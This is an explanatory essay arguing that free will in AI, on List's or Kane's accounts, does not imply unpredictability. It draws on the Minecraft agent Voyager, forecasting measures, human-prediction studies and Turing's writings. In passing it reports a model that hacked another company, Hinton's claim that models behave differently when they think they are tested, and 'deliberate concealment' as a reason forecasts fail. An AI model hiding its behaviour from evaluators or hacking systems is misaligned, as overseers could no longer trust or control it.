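# Free will and the unpredictability of advanced AI

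## The claim about free will, and what it means to predict a machine

Free will is, roughly, the capacity of a rational agent to choose among several courses of action. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether human beings have it. Artificial intelligence (AI) now raises the same question about machines, together with a practical one. AI systems write, plan and operate computers with little supervision, and often nobody, their makers included, can say beforehand exactly what they will do. A popular argument explains the practical difficulty by the philosophical idea:

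1. Advanced AI will have free will.
2. Whatever has free will is unpredictable.
3. So advanced AI will be unpredictable.

Anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. Few people state the whole argument, though, and its parts mostly appear separately. A 2019 article at Mind Matters, a website about natural and artificial intelligence, comes fairly close. It argues that an AI guaranteed to behave well must be completely predictable, that an AI that is not stupid must make its own decisions, and that no system can meet both requirements. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that AI is an agent, and compared it to a knife that could decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder; the transcript is in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI,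 predicted in a single talk that reasoning will make AI less predictable and that future AI agents will be self-aware, according to Reuters' *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, and a listener can easily merge the two predictions. By July 2026, after an OpenAI model had hacked another company, the idea was familiar enough for The National to rebut it in an editorial, *No, AI does not have 'free will'* (2026).

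### Free will, agency, sentience and consciousness

Popular versions of the argument confuse four ideas. Agency is acting towards goals based on representations of the world. For example, a delivery robot that keeps a map of a building and replans its route when it meets a locked door has some agency. Sentience is the capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain. Most philosophers in this debate use "consciousness" to mean much the same as sentience, that there is something it is like to be the creature in question. In everyday speech, the word also covers awareness, in the sense of registering that something is so. Free will adds choice and control to agency, and it does not obviously require any experience.

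In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that consciousness is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will. A system could in principle choose and control its actions without feeling anything, and a being could have experiences without ever choosing anything. List grants that humans and other complex animals may well have both consciousness and free will, and that some researchers see a closer connection between the two.

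The distinction matters when people offer evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, told The Telegraph in October 2026 that AI is already conscious. According to IT之家's Chinese summary of the interview, *“AI教父”辛顿再抛悲观论* (2026), his reason was that models change their behaviour when they think someone is testing them. Hinton takes this to show awareness, which he considers basically the same thing as consciousness. Yann LeCun, who shared the award, regards AI consciousness as an illusion. Whoever is right, noticing a test is evidence of awareness in the everyday sense, but inferring experience from that awareness requires a further argument, and inferring free will from experience requires another. Harari's claim, which concerns agency, is also disputed. Margaryan (2025) replies in *AI is not an agent* that AI is a tool.

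### Determinism and freedom

A system is deterministic when its state at one time, together with its laws or rules, fixes all its later states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* quotes Laplace's classic description, in which an intelligence that knew every force and every position at one instant, and could analyse them all, would find nothing uncertain in the future or the past.

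Philosophers disagree about what determinism would mean for free will. Compatibilists think that free will can exist in a deterministic world. Libertarians about free will think that it cannot, because a free choice requires more than one possible future, but they believe people do make free choices. Sceptics think that nobody has free will. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60% of respondents called themselves compatibilists.

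None of these positions has to treat unpredictability as part of free will. On a compatibilist view, free choices can follow from a person's reasons and character, and a friend who knows those can often predict the choice. Libertarians have more sympathy for the idea that free will involves unpredictability, since they hold that nothing in the present settles an open choice. But an open choice can still be easy to predict. A parent could abandon a child at a railway station and almost certainly will not. List concludes that free will is consistent with predictability, unlike Krausová and Hazan (2013) and Sanchis (2018), who link free will to unpredictability.

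According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, determinism has no logical connection to predictability by humans or other finite agents. A deterministic system can be impossible for any such agent to predict, because the calculation is too large for any available computer or because tiny measurement errors grow. An indeterministic system can also be easy to predict. Physicists can say very accurately how much of a gram of radium will remain after a century, even though nothing fixes when a given atom will decay, on the standard reading of quantum theory. So knowing that computers follow rules is little help in judging whether anyone can foresee what they do.

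### Why freedom and surprise seem to belong together

Part of the premise's appeal may be psychological. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, a review of experiments on lay opinion, describes a story that researchers gave students. In it, a supercomputer deduces from the laws of nature, twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, that he will rob a bank at a stated hour in 2195, and he does. Some participants in the pilot study rejected the story as impossible because Jeremy must have free will. They may only have been unable to set aside a belief that the universe is indeterministic, but they treated perfect prediction and free will as incompatible.

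Other psychologists have used judgments of predictability to measure belief in free will. Pronin and Kugler (2010) found that students rated their own decisions as less predictable than those of people close to them, and took this as a sign that people credit themselves with more free will. Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024), in *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, repeated the experiment three times with 1,031 people in all. In a small Hong Kong sample, predictability ratings on a seven-point scale averaged 3.63 for one's own life and 4.34 for another person's. In the largest study, the gap appeared when each participant rated only one of the two, but the researchers found no support for it when the same participants rated both. They also say it is unclear whether lay people connect unpredictability with free will at all, so the result is better evidence about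 how people see themselves than about that connection.

People also infer minds from unpredictability. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues gave people descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably, and people humanised the unpredictable ones significantly more, as *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* reports. Some researchers make a similar inference. *Predictable or Not?* presents experiments on risky choices and takes incomplete predictability as a hint that free will may exist. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* suggests that computations nobody can repeat exactly might be a basis for agency in AI. The popular argument's premise that free things are unpredictable does not imply that unpredictable things are free, since dice are unpredictable but not free. And if people attribute minds to whatever surprises them,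 AI's unpredictability causes some of the belief that AI has free will, so that part of the belief cannot also explain the unpredictability.

### What "unpredictable" leaves out

"This system is unpredictable" is an incomplete statement until five things are fixed:

- the predictor, meaning whoever or whatever makes the forecast, with so much computing power and time;
- the information the predictor has;
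- the level of detail, from the exact next output to the general result;
- the horizon, or how far ahead the forecast reaches;
- the standard of success.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes a research field of that name, gives the example of a language model that writes marketing speeches. Nobody can predict the wording, and a customer who wants an original speech would be disappointed if anybody could. Predicting whether the speech will follow the outline and avoid offensive content is a separate task, and probably a far easier one. Predicting whether it will raise sales over the long run is a third task.

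The paper makes the point exact. Choose a family F of predictors with a budget b of computing power, data and time. Let H be the history they can see up to time t, V the outcome they must forecast, h the horizon, and S a penalty for bad forecasts. Unpredictability Q is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can reach:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V at t+h | H), v ) ], over all p̂ in F with budget b

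Here p̂ is the predictor's forecast, a set of probabilities, and v is the outcome. On this definition, a system can become easier to predict without changing if someone finds better data or a faster computer. If nothing in the process is random and the family contains every computable predictor, Q falls to zero, but no real forecaster can use every computable predictor.

Six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average performance of 62.5%, illustrate the definition. Car A's results depend on how winding the road is and car B's on how foggy it is, so a simple one-variable formula forecasts each of them well. Forecasting cars C and D takes both variables. Even with both, formulas that simple forecast cars E and F poorly. Car A's owner therefore knows when to take the train instead, unlike car E's owner. But predictability is of little use without performance, since a car that failed on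 every trip would also be perfectly predictable.

The Mind Matters argument is mistaken about how much detail a safety guarantee requires. To guarantee that an AI will never do harm, someone must foresee only that coarse fact about its behaviour, not each action it will take. The article assumes the guarantee requires complete predictability, and this stronger requirement conflicts with the AI making decisions.

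### Judging a forecast that comes as a probability

Many useful forecasts of AI behaviour are probabilities. A single outcome can seldom show whether a probability was right, so people evaluate many forecasts together. A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

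Scoring rules also reward forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. Suppose a system does A nine times in ten and B otherwise, with no discernible pattern. A forecaster who always gives A a 90% chance averages 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. One who is always certain of A averages 0.10, and one who always says 50% averages 0.25. Forecasting the true frequency gives the best average score, and rules with that property are called proper.

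Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains even for this best forecaster. It is the sum of −p log₂ p over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each, and it is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. The nine-in-ten system has an entropy of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits per choice.

| Chance of A | Entropy per choice | Best average Brier score | Chance that ten choices are all A |
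|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.25 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 0.21 | 3% |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.09 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 | 90% |

Nobody can be certain of the next choice from either the coin or the nine-in-ten system, but the system is far easier to plan around, since someone who prepares for A every time is ready nine times in ten. Predictability also depends on the level of detail. Over 100 of the system's choices, the best possible guess at the exact sequence has about one chance in 38,000 of being right, while the number of As will be between 84 and 96 about 97% of the time.

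However, entropy doesn't measure how serious an outcome is. If B means deleting a customer's records, a 10% chance of it is unacceptable whatever the entropy, while a full bit of uncertainty between two harmless greetings doesn't matter.

### How a language model arrives at its output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This method, called sampling, deliberately introduces randomness into the output.

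A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choice of each token is. The software divides the model's raw score for each token by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and A is nine times as likely as B at temperature 1. Halving the temperature squares the ratio to 81 to 1, so the software picks A 98.8% of the time. Doubling it reduces the ratio to 3 to 1, so the software picks A 75% of the time. Near zero, the software picks the most likely token almost every time.

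The draw usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is also a deterministic program. Someone who had the model, the text and the generator's starting value could in principle reproduce an answer, barring small differences in how the hardware rounds numbers. An ordinary user has only the text, and sees the answer change from one attempt to the next.

Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token of that reasoning is sampled at random too, and the answer depends on it, so a forecaster who wants the exact answer has more to predict. An AI agent also acts through tools. The model can output an instruction to search the web, run a program or send a message, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The agent's next action depends on that result, so a forecaster has to know the agent's environment as well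 as the model.

### Reasons a forecast can fail

Sampling is a shallow source of unpredictability, because anyone can turn the temperature down. Others go deeper:

- Hidden rules: the system follows fixed rules that the predictor does not know.
- Computation with no shortcut: the predictor knows the rules but can learn the outcome only by running them step by step.
- Reaction to the prediction: the system receives the forecast and acts on it, perhaps by doing the opposite.
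- Chaos: differences too small to measure grow until they decide the outcome.
- Superior skill: the system finds better moves than the predictor can find.
- Deliberate concealment: being predicted would cost the system something, so it randomises or hides what it will do.
- Agency: the system picks its own means to a goal, including means that nobody thought of.

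## Free choice in people and in a Minecraft agent

Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game with no fixed goal in which players gather materials and turn them into better and better tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built it around OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They gave it a standing instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible and let it choose what to do next.

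Voyager works in a loop. The software sends GPT-4 a description of the agent's possessions, surroundings, health and hunger, and the tasks it has completed and failed. GPT-4 proposes a new task that isn't too hard, then writes a short program to carry it out. The software runs the program in the game and returns any problem as text, for example that making a stick will take two more planks. GPT-4 revises the program, and a second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the task is done. If it is, the software saves the program in a library for later use. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to another task. Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents the researchers compared it with.

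Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, argued in 2025 that Voyager has what he calls functional free will. He explains in ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* that nobody can observe a system "from the inside", so the test is whether outside observers must assume it makes free choices to understand its behaviour. In the abstract of his paper, which Neuroscience News reprints in *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he concludes that Voyager and an imaginary assassin drone named Spitenik both meet this test. He does not claim there that either is conscious, or that their intentions alter physical chains of cause and effect.

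If Martela is right that Voyager, a Minecraft agent, has free will, then the first premise of the popular argument came true in 2023. Voyager is then a good case for testing the second premise, that whatever has free will is unpredictable.

### List's three conditions

Martela builds on the work of Christian List, who holds that free will is consistent with predictability. List gives three conditions, which are each necessary and together sufficient:

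- Intentional agency: the entity can act towards goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it has different courses of action that it could take.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List tests whether something is an intentional agent with a method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, an observer predicts its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer assumes it will work as its maker intended, so an alarm clock will ring at the time it is set for. From the intentional stance, the observer attributes beliefs and goals to it and expects it to do whatever would serve those goals if those beliefs were true. Dennett defines an intentional system as anything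 that people can "usefully and voluminously" predict from the intentional stance. List treats such success only as evidence of intentional agency, in the way that a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to.

Voyager does well on intentional agency because it has a goal, a running description of its situation and a record of what has failed, and it uses all three to choose its next task. A critic may reply that language models have no stable beliefs, since their answers can change with the wording of a question. List answers, following the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that an accurate picture of the world helps in predicting text, so a model may acquire one as a by-product of training. Whether a given model has done so is largely an empirical question. The answer matters less for Voyager, because much of the information it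 acts on is stored as text and code outside the model, where anyone can read it.

List argues that any agent has alternative possibilities. To explain a vote, a political scientist assumes that the voter had several parties to choose from, weighed them and picked one. An explanation of why Voyager went for coal rather than a sheep has the same form, and would make no sense if coal had been the only option.

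An intention causally controls an act only if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would also have acted that way with it in similar circumstances. Wang and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to testing this. They emptied Voyager's inventory, put it in a new world and asked for something it had not made before: a diamond pickaxe, a golden sword, a bucket of lava or a compass. It produced the right item in all three attempts at each. The result changed with the goal, while the agent and its library of skills stayed the same. In another test, the researchers replaced Voyager's choice of tasks with a random one, and the number of items it discovered fell by 93%. This is weaker evidence of control, because it shows that sensible task choice matters but does not link a particular act to a particular intention.

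However, people supplied those four goals and the standing instruction. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that we should see such machines as collaborating with the humans who start and supervise them. List replies that a system exhibits a form of free will while it is making choices, even if it makes them only when prompted. He is generally more cautious than Martela, and sets out criteria without claiming that any current system meets them.

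### How fixed code can leave options open

The obvious objection is that Voyager is software, and if a program's complete state fixes its next step, it can never do anything else. Voyager's designers also removed most of the deliberate randomness. They set GPT-4's temperature to 0 for everything except choosing tasks, where they used 0.1 to encourage variety. If one token is nine times as likely as another at temperature 1, then at 0.1 the model picks the less likely one about once in 3.5 billion draws, so chance matters only when two options are nearly tied.

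List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose an agent can be in either of two code-level states. In both it is hungry, has wheat and a fishing rod, and wants food. The code leads from state 1 to baking bread and from state 2 to fishing. An observer who knows which state the agent is in sees only one possible next step. An observer who describes it by its goals, beliefs and situation sees two, because that description fits both states. List thinks choice belongs to the level of agency, so the options that matter are the ones open at that level, as long as the agent-level description explains the behaviour best.

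An incompatibilist will say that the second observer just knows less. A tossed coin also has two open outcomes for anyone who ignores its exact speed and spin. List can reply that a coin has no goals and so fails the test of agency, but that doesn't answer the objection that an agent in state 1 was always going to bake bread. I don't see how List could satisfy someone who finds this objection decisive, but that person would have to say the same about humans if physics turned out to be deterministic.

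Even if a system has open options in List's sense, someone with its complete code-level state and a fast enough computer could still work out its next step.

### Who would deny that Voyager is free

Many philosophers require more for free will than List does. Libertarians such as Robert Kane require real indeterminism in some of an agent's choices, and they don't mean the randomness that a temperature of 0.1 adds to a language model's output. List discusses others who reach more negative conclusions about AI. Farnsworth (2017) holds that the main thing today's robots lack for free will is being a "Kantian whole", roughly a system, like an organism, whose parts exist for and by means of the whole. Voyager isn't one, because it doesn't build or repair the computers it runs on. Floridi and Sanders (2004) require human-like internal states for free will, but allow that an artificial system might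 be a moral agent without free will.

List does not ascribe free will to chess computers. He ascribes it only where treating a system as a choice-making agent explains the system clearly better than the alternatives. We can describe a chess program as choosing, since it considers the legal moves and picks the one that scores best against its objective, but we can equally describe it as a rule that takes each board position to the next, with no mention of choice. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, did credit a chess program with a little free will, because it considers alternatives.

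This seems to me the weakest point in List's account. The rule from position to position exists in principle, but for a strong chess program nobody could write it out or use it. Anyone playing against such a program does better by assuming that it wants to win. List allows that a system may qualify if it is so complex that non-intentional explanations are infeasible in practice, and by that standard modern chess programs have a better claim than he admits. If they do qualify, free will in List's sense is a much less remarkable property than the popular argument suggests.

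None of these disagreements affects how hard Voyager is to predict. If Farnsworth is right that Voyager has no free will because it isn't alive, its next program is still just as hard to guess.

### Whether a free choice has to be a surprise

List dislikes alcohol and orders a non-alcoholic drink every time he goes to a restaurant. His friends can predict the order because he chooses for reasons they understand. He still faces a choice, and what he drinks is up to him.

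In a chapter of Romportl, Ircing and colleagues' *Beyond AI* (2013), Krausová and Hazan instead define free will as an independent force that can set its own purposes and change its intentions "deliberately and unpredictably". They argue that human decisions are very probably unpredictable, given the biology of the brain and quantum physics. They also argue that a machine that can never depart from its rules or decide at random cannot reach an original understanding of its own. As a next step, they propose giving an AI a quantum random generator so that it can decide "in a completely illogical way" at any time.

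Adding a random generator to an AI would make it free only if randomness could also make dice free. Alan Turing noted in 1950 that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, but said he would not use the phrase himself. Even if brains are unpredictable, it takes a further argument to show that unpredictability makes a choice free rather than merely accompanying it, as it might accompany a tic.

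*A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (Sanchis, 2018) gives randomness a smaller role. On this model, an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another at random. In the paper's example, an agent has to reach a place within ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks in fine weather. One sunny day it decides to walk, questions that choice for reasons partly or wholly unknown to it, and picks at random between driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

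Sanchis is right that the predictable stage matters, since without it the agent would behave erratically. But on List's account, the random stage gives the agent less control. If a random draw leads it to drive on a sunny day, its goals did not make the difference. Voyager also shows how much the two definitions differ. It hardly fits Sanchis's model because nearly all its randomness is turned off, yet it is Martela's main example of a machine with free will.

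The physicist Mark Hadley makes defiance the central feature of free choice. List cites his *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025) in the same discussion. In *Free Will and Physics*, Hadley describes a simple program that decides whether to drink a cup of water. Its probability of drinking rises with its thirst level, and a pseudo-random number determines each decision. When someone tells it "You will drink the water", the program classifies this as a challenge and tends to do the opposite. In a blind test, a person behind a screen either made the decisions or passed on the computer's. After ten exchanges, a questioner guessed which, and was right in 7 of 19 tests, where chance would give nine or ten. But the person could only use preset actions and explanations, so the test left out most of the ways people reveal their reasons.

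Hadley's model supports less of the popular argument than it first appears to. In *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, he says that free will must be unpredictable to an observer, but his program is deterministic. He explains that such a machine is unpredictable because the observer doesn't know enough about it, and that an engineer who knew its design and internal state could predict it. He also sees no need for quantum randomness, which would make no discernible difference to behaviour. So by his account, an agent can show everything we call free will and still be predictable to someone with that knowledge.

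Libertarians have a better case for linking free will to unpredictability. Kane's best-known example is a businesswoman who sees an assault in an alley on her way to an important meeting. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. Kane supposes that this conflict produces real indeterminism in her brain, so that nothing beforehand settles what she will do. Whichever she chooses, she acts for her own reasons. He calls such choices self-forming because they shape the character behind later choices. Critics object that the outcome then looks like luck. Kane replies that she was trying to do both things, so either way she succeeds at something she was trying to do.

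Even Kane doesn't think every free act has to be open in this way. When the Church demanded that Martin Luther renounce his criticisms, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. Kane accepts that Luther's character may have determined his answer, and that his friends may have known what he would say. The act was still free if Luther had formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. On this view, a free being must have made some choices that nobody could have predicted with certainty, but it may be predictable most of the time.

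The popular argument therefore needs one meaning of "free will" that makes both of its first two lines true, and neither List's nor Kane's does. On List's understanding, some AI systems plausibly have free will or soon will, but it doesn't make them unpredictable. Kane's does require some unpredictable choices, but there is little reason to think that Voyager or anything like it has ever made one. Adding a random generator would not be enough for Kane, because the indeterminism has to lie in the agent's own struggle between reasons.

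Some accounts tie freedom to a more radical kind of unpredictability. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, for example, Aaronson explores "Knightian freedom", in which even the probabilities are unknowable. It is an open question whether people have this kind of freedom, but researchers can measure how well anyone can predict them in practice.

### How well people can be predicted

In *Quantum Computing Since Democritus* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes a program he wrote for a class at Berkeley to guess which of two keys, "f" or "d", a person would press next. Such a program needs no theory of the mind, because it can count which key the person has tended to press after each recent pattern and predict that key. People trying to type at random tend to switch keys too often. Aaronson's program was right 70% to 80% of the time, and he couldn't beat it himself,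 even though he knew how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50%, and when asked how, he said that he "just used his free will".

That is a classroom demonstration, not a controlled study, but it is easy to repeat. It also shows how naturally the student equated freedom with randomness, although his classmates were presumably just as free despite being worse at acting randomly.

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to predict choices from brain scans. Fourteen people lay in a scanner watching a stream of letters, and pressed a left or right button whenever they felt the urge. They then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The researchers used a pattern-recognition program to guess the button from brain activity up to seven seconds before that moment. They thought the real lead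 might be as long as ten seconds, because the blood flow that scanners measure lags behind neural activity.

The program was right only about 60% of the time, although news reports made this sound like the end of free will. If every guess had the same 60% chance of being right, each press still had 0.97 bits of uncertainty out of a possible 1. Lages and Jaworska (2012) predicted each press about as well without a scanner, using only the person's earlier presses. The scans may therefore have partly picked up the habits that Aaronson's program exploits. The task also gave people no reason to prefer either button, so it removed the kind of information that List's friends use to predict his drink.

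The broadest attempt so far is Centaur, a model that Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025). They further trained Llama, an open language model from Meta, on more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They then tested it on participants whose data they had held back. On average, Centaur gave a probability of about 64% to the response that the person actually made (geometric mean), compared with about 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. These percentages aren't comparable with Aaronson's, since many of the tasks offered more than two options.

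Critics doubt that Centaur thinks like a person. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test, where people manage about seven. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but less serious for its use as a forecaster, because a forecaster doesn't have to resemble what it forecasts. A criticism by Wei Liu and Nai Ding matters more for forecasting. They removed or altered the instructions for several tasks, and Centaur still beat the specialised models on some of them. This suggests that it relies on statistical patterns in people's responses rather than on understanding what people are trying to do. If so, it may do worse in unfamiliar situations.

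So people are partly predictable, at least in laboratories, and better data and models improve the predictions. A figure of 60% or 64% need not trouble anyone who believes in free will, because publishing a better model presumably doesn't make people less free.

### Predicting an agent by its goals

In his essay *True Believers* (1981), Dennett imagines a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle but has no notion of beliefs or desires. The Martian watches an ordinary person who has just overheard a woman's side of a telephone call with her husband. He is coming home within the hour with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The person predicts that a car will pull up with two people in it, one of them carrying a bottle. This looks like magic to the Martian, who needed an enormous calculation to make the same prediction.

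The same method partly works on Voyager. Someone who knew only its goal and the rules of Minecraft could not have guessed a line of its code, but might have made some good, less detailed forecasts.

| Forecast from the goal | Outcome | Average rounds of prompting |
|---|---|---|
| It will make a wooden tool | 3 of 3 runs | 6 |
| It will make a stone tool | 3 of 3 runs | 11 |
| It will make an iron tool | 3 of 3 runs | 21 |
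| It will make a diamond tool | 1 of 3 runs | 102 |
| It will make the item requested in a new world | 12 of 12 attempts | 18 to 21, depending on the item |

These are small numbers, and we learn little from the order of the tools, because the game imposes it. Knowing an agent's goal is also not enough to predict what it will do. Two other agents in the study, ReAct and Reflexion, had the same goal of exploring but never made even a wooden tool in 160 rounds. Taking the intentional stance means assuming that an agent is competent, which a forecaster has to check separately.

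This kind of prediction also fails when an agent has odd beliefs. Voyager sometimes set itself the task of making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and GPT-4 tended to use cobblestone as fuel, though it doesn't burn in the game. An observer who assumed the agent knew the rules would not have expected either mistake. After seeing the cobblestone mistake once, however, the observer can infer that the agent believes cobblestone burns and expect the same mistake again, without reading any code.

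Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* quotes Martela making much the same point, that we need to assume such agents have free will to predict their behaviour. A sceptic could say that an agent's goals and beliefs are enough to predict its behaviour, without calling it free. That objection seems fair, but it weakens the popular argument, because Martela's reason for saying that Voyager has free will is that the assumption helps people predict it.

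### What sentience would add

Sentience is an even weaker reason to expect an AI to be unpredictable, though popular versions of the argument often confuse it with free will. A forecast depends on how a system's inner states lead to behaviour. Philosophers sometimes imagine a "zombie", a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If such a being is possible, it is just as predictable as the person it copies. Dennett thought the idea makes no sense, because anything that worked in all the same ways would be conscious too. On that view, a forecaster who understands how the system works has left nothing out.

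Experience may come with changes in behaviour. A creature that feels pain will usually try to avoid it, which tends to make the creature easier to predict. Most people can say what someone will do after touching a hot stove, and a dog's owner knows how the dog will react when the lead comes off its hook. If a sentient AI were hard to predict, the reason would have to be something other than its sentience, such as how many options it could think of or how much it knew that the forecaster didn't. Voyager already receives its hunger level as a number on every round. If a later version also felt hungry, a forecaster would still use that number to predict what it was about to do.

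## Turing's 1950 program: fully determined, yet unpredictable to outsiders

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing described a program, far simpler than Voyager, that he had set up on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. Observers saw only its replies, whereas anyone running Voyager can read its goal, its hunger level and every program it writes. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from his program's replies to predict its reply to an untried number.

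Turing was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because machines follow fixed rules and nobody could write rules for everything a person might do. He agreed that no rulebook could cover every case, such as a traffic signal that shows red and green together. But he distinguished rules that a person consciously follows from laws that describe how a person's body behaves. People may obey such laws without anyone having found them. His program followed fixed rules, yet he doubted that a thousand years of watching it would reveal them.

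The doubt is reasonable because there are 10^16 possible inputs. Collecting every reply at two seconds each would take over 600 million years. In a thousand years, an observer could collect about 16 billion replies, fewer than two for every million inputs. The observer would have to find a pattern to predict the rest.

Turing did not print the program, but a toy version based on a method of the mathematician John von Neumann shows how a short rule can produce results that are hard to trace back to it. The toy program squares a four-figure number, writes the result with eight figures, adding a leading zero if needed, and keeps the middle four. It then repeats this twice. Starting from 1234 gives 5227, 3215 and 3362. Starting from 1235 gives 5252, 5835 and 0472. Someone who saw only that 1234 led to 3362 and 1235 to 0472 would have little reason to think of squaring.

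If each unit of storage held one binary digit, there were 2^1000 possible programs, or about 10^301. A sixteen-figure reply carries about 53 bits of information, so an observer with unlimited computing power would need only about twenty replies to rule out nearly every program that behaves differently from the real one. But no computer could check 10^301 programs one at a time. Turing's challenge therefore depends on there being no much quicker method, which he did not prove. Nobody has proved that fast programs of this sort can resist every fast method of prediction. Such a proof would settle whether P equals NP, an open problem in computer science.

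An observer who had only the program's inputs and outputs could not predict the figures in its reply, but could predict that there would be sixteen of them and that they would arrive within two seconds.

### Lovelace's dictum and the roulette wheel

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer Charles Babbage designed but never finished, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". One version of her objection is that a machine can never surprise people. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, because he calculated what to expect in a hurry and took risks. He blamed the objection on the false assumption that whoever knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it.

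Turing went further in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a 1951 radio talk. He thought Lovelace was right about how people used computers, since mathematicians planned each calculation in advance and wanted as little doubt as possible about the result. A working machine does only what its programmers order, but they need not know what their orders will lead to, just as a gardener can grow a plant without understanding germination. If a program did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, Turing was inclined to say the machine had originated it.

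In the same talk, he noted that behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, while a programmed computer is completely determined. He suggested two ways to resolve this. The feeling of free will may be an illusion, or people may really have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it. He did not know how to decide between these possibilities, but in either case a machine that imitates a brain has to appear free. A designer could make it depend on a roulette wheel or some radium, but neither is necessary, because it is easy to build a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works.

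A year earlier, Turing had declined to call a computer with a random element free, and had pointed out that a computer using the digits of π would look much the same from outside. So an observer can't tell from random-looking behaviour whether a machine is deterministic, let alone whether it is free.

### Whether surprise could make a machine free

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot finds a new form of compatibilism in these remarks. In a 1948 report, Turing called intelligence an "emotional" concept, meaning that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own state of mind and training as on the thing itself. One person may find a machine intelligent while another, who has worked out its rules, does not. Proudfoot argues that Turing thought of free will in the same way. On this view, something has free will if and only if it appears to have it to normal observers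 in normal conditions. For a machine, the normal observer is a teacher who trains it without knowing its inner workings. Proudfoot compares free will to colour. An object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions, even though its particles have no colour. Similarly, an action could be free even if earlier events determined it.

Proudfoot rejects two other readings. In the first, which she attributes to Aaronson among others, Turing solved the problem of free will by holding that the mind is indeterministic or unpredictable. Turing's later writings drop the idea, found in his unpublished early essay "Nature of Spirit", of a will that determines how atoms in the brain behave. Also, someone who thought freedom needed real chance would not have accepted the digits of π as a substitute. In the second reading, Jack Copeland's, Turing thought a deterministic machine could imitate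 a brain and even deserve to be called one, but its apparent free will would be "mere sham". Proudfoot objects that Turing was willing to say that such a machine had originated something.

The 1951 talk supports Proudfoot against Copeland, since Turing speaks of a sham only on the assumption that people have a free will which their behaviour does not reveal. The talk fits less well with her own view that being free is a matter of appearing free to normal observers. If that were right, it would be fairly easy to decide whether the feeling of free will is an illusion, but Turing said he did not know how anyone could. It is also Proudfoot, not Turing, who extends the word "emotional" from intelligence to free will.

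Her view would reverse the popular argument. A machine would count as free partly because it surprised its teachers, so its freedom could not explain why it surprised them.

### Giving the observer the rules

If Turing had handed over his program, an observer could have found any reply by working through the instructions. For some programs, there may be no quicker way.

Rule 30, which the physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram began studying in the 1980s, is simple enough to work out by hand. It is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that a fixed rule updates again and again. Each cell holds 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

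| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

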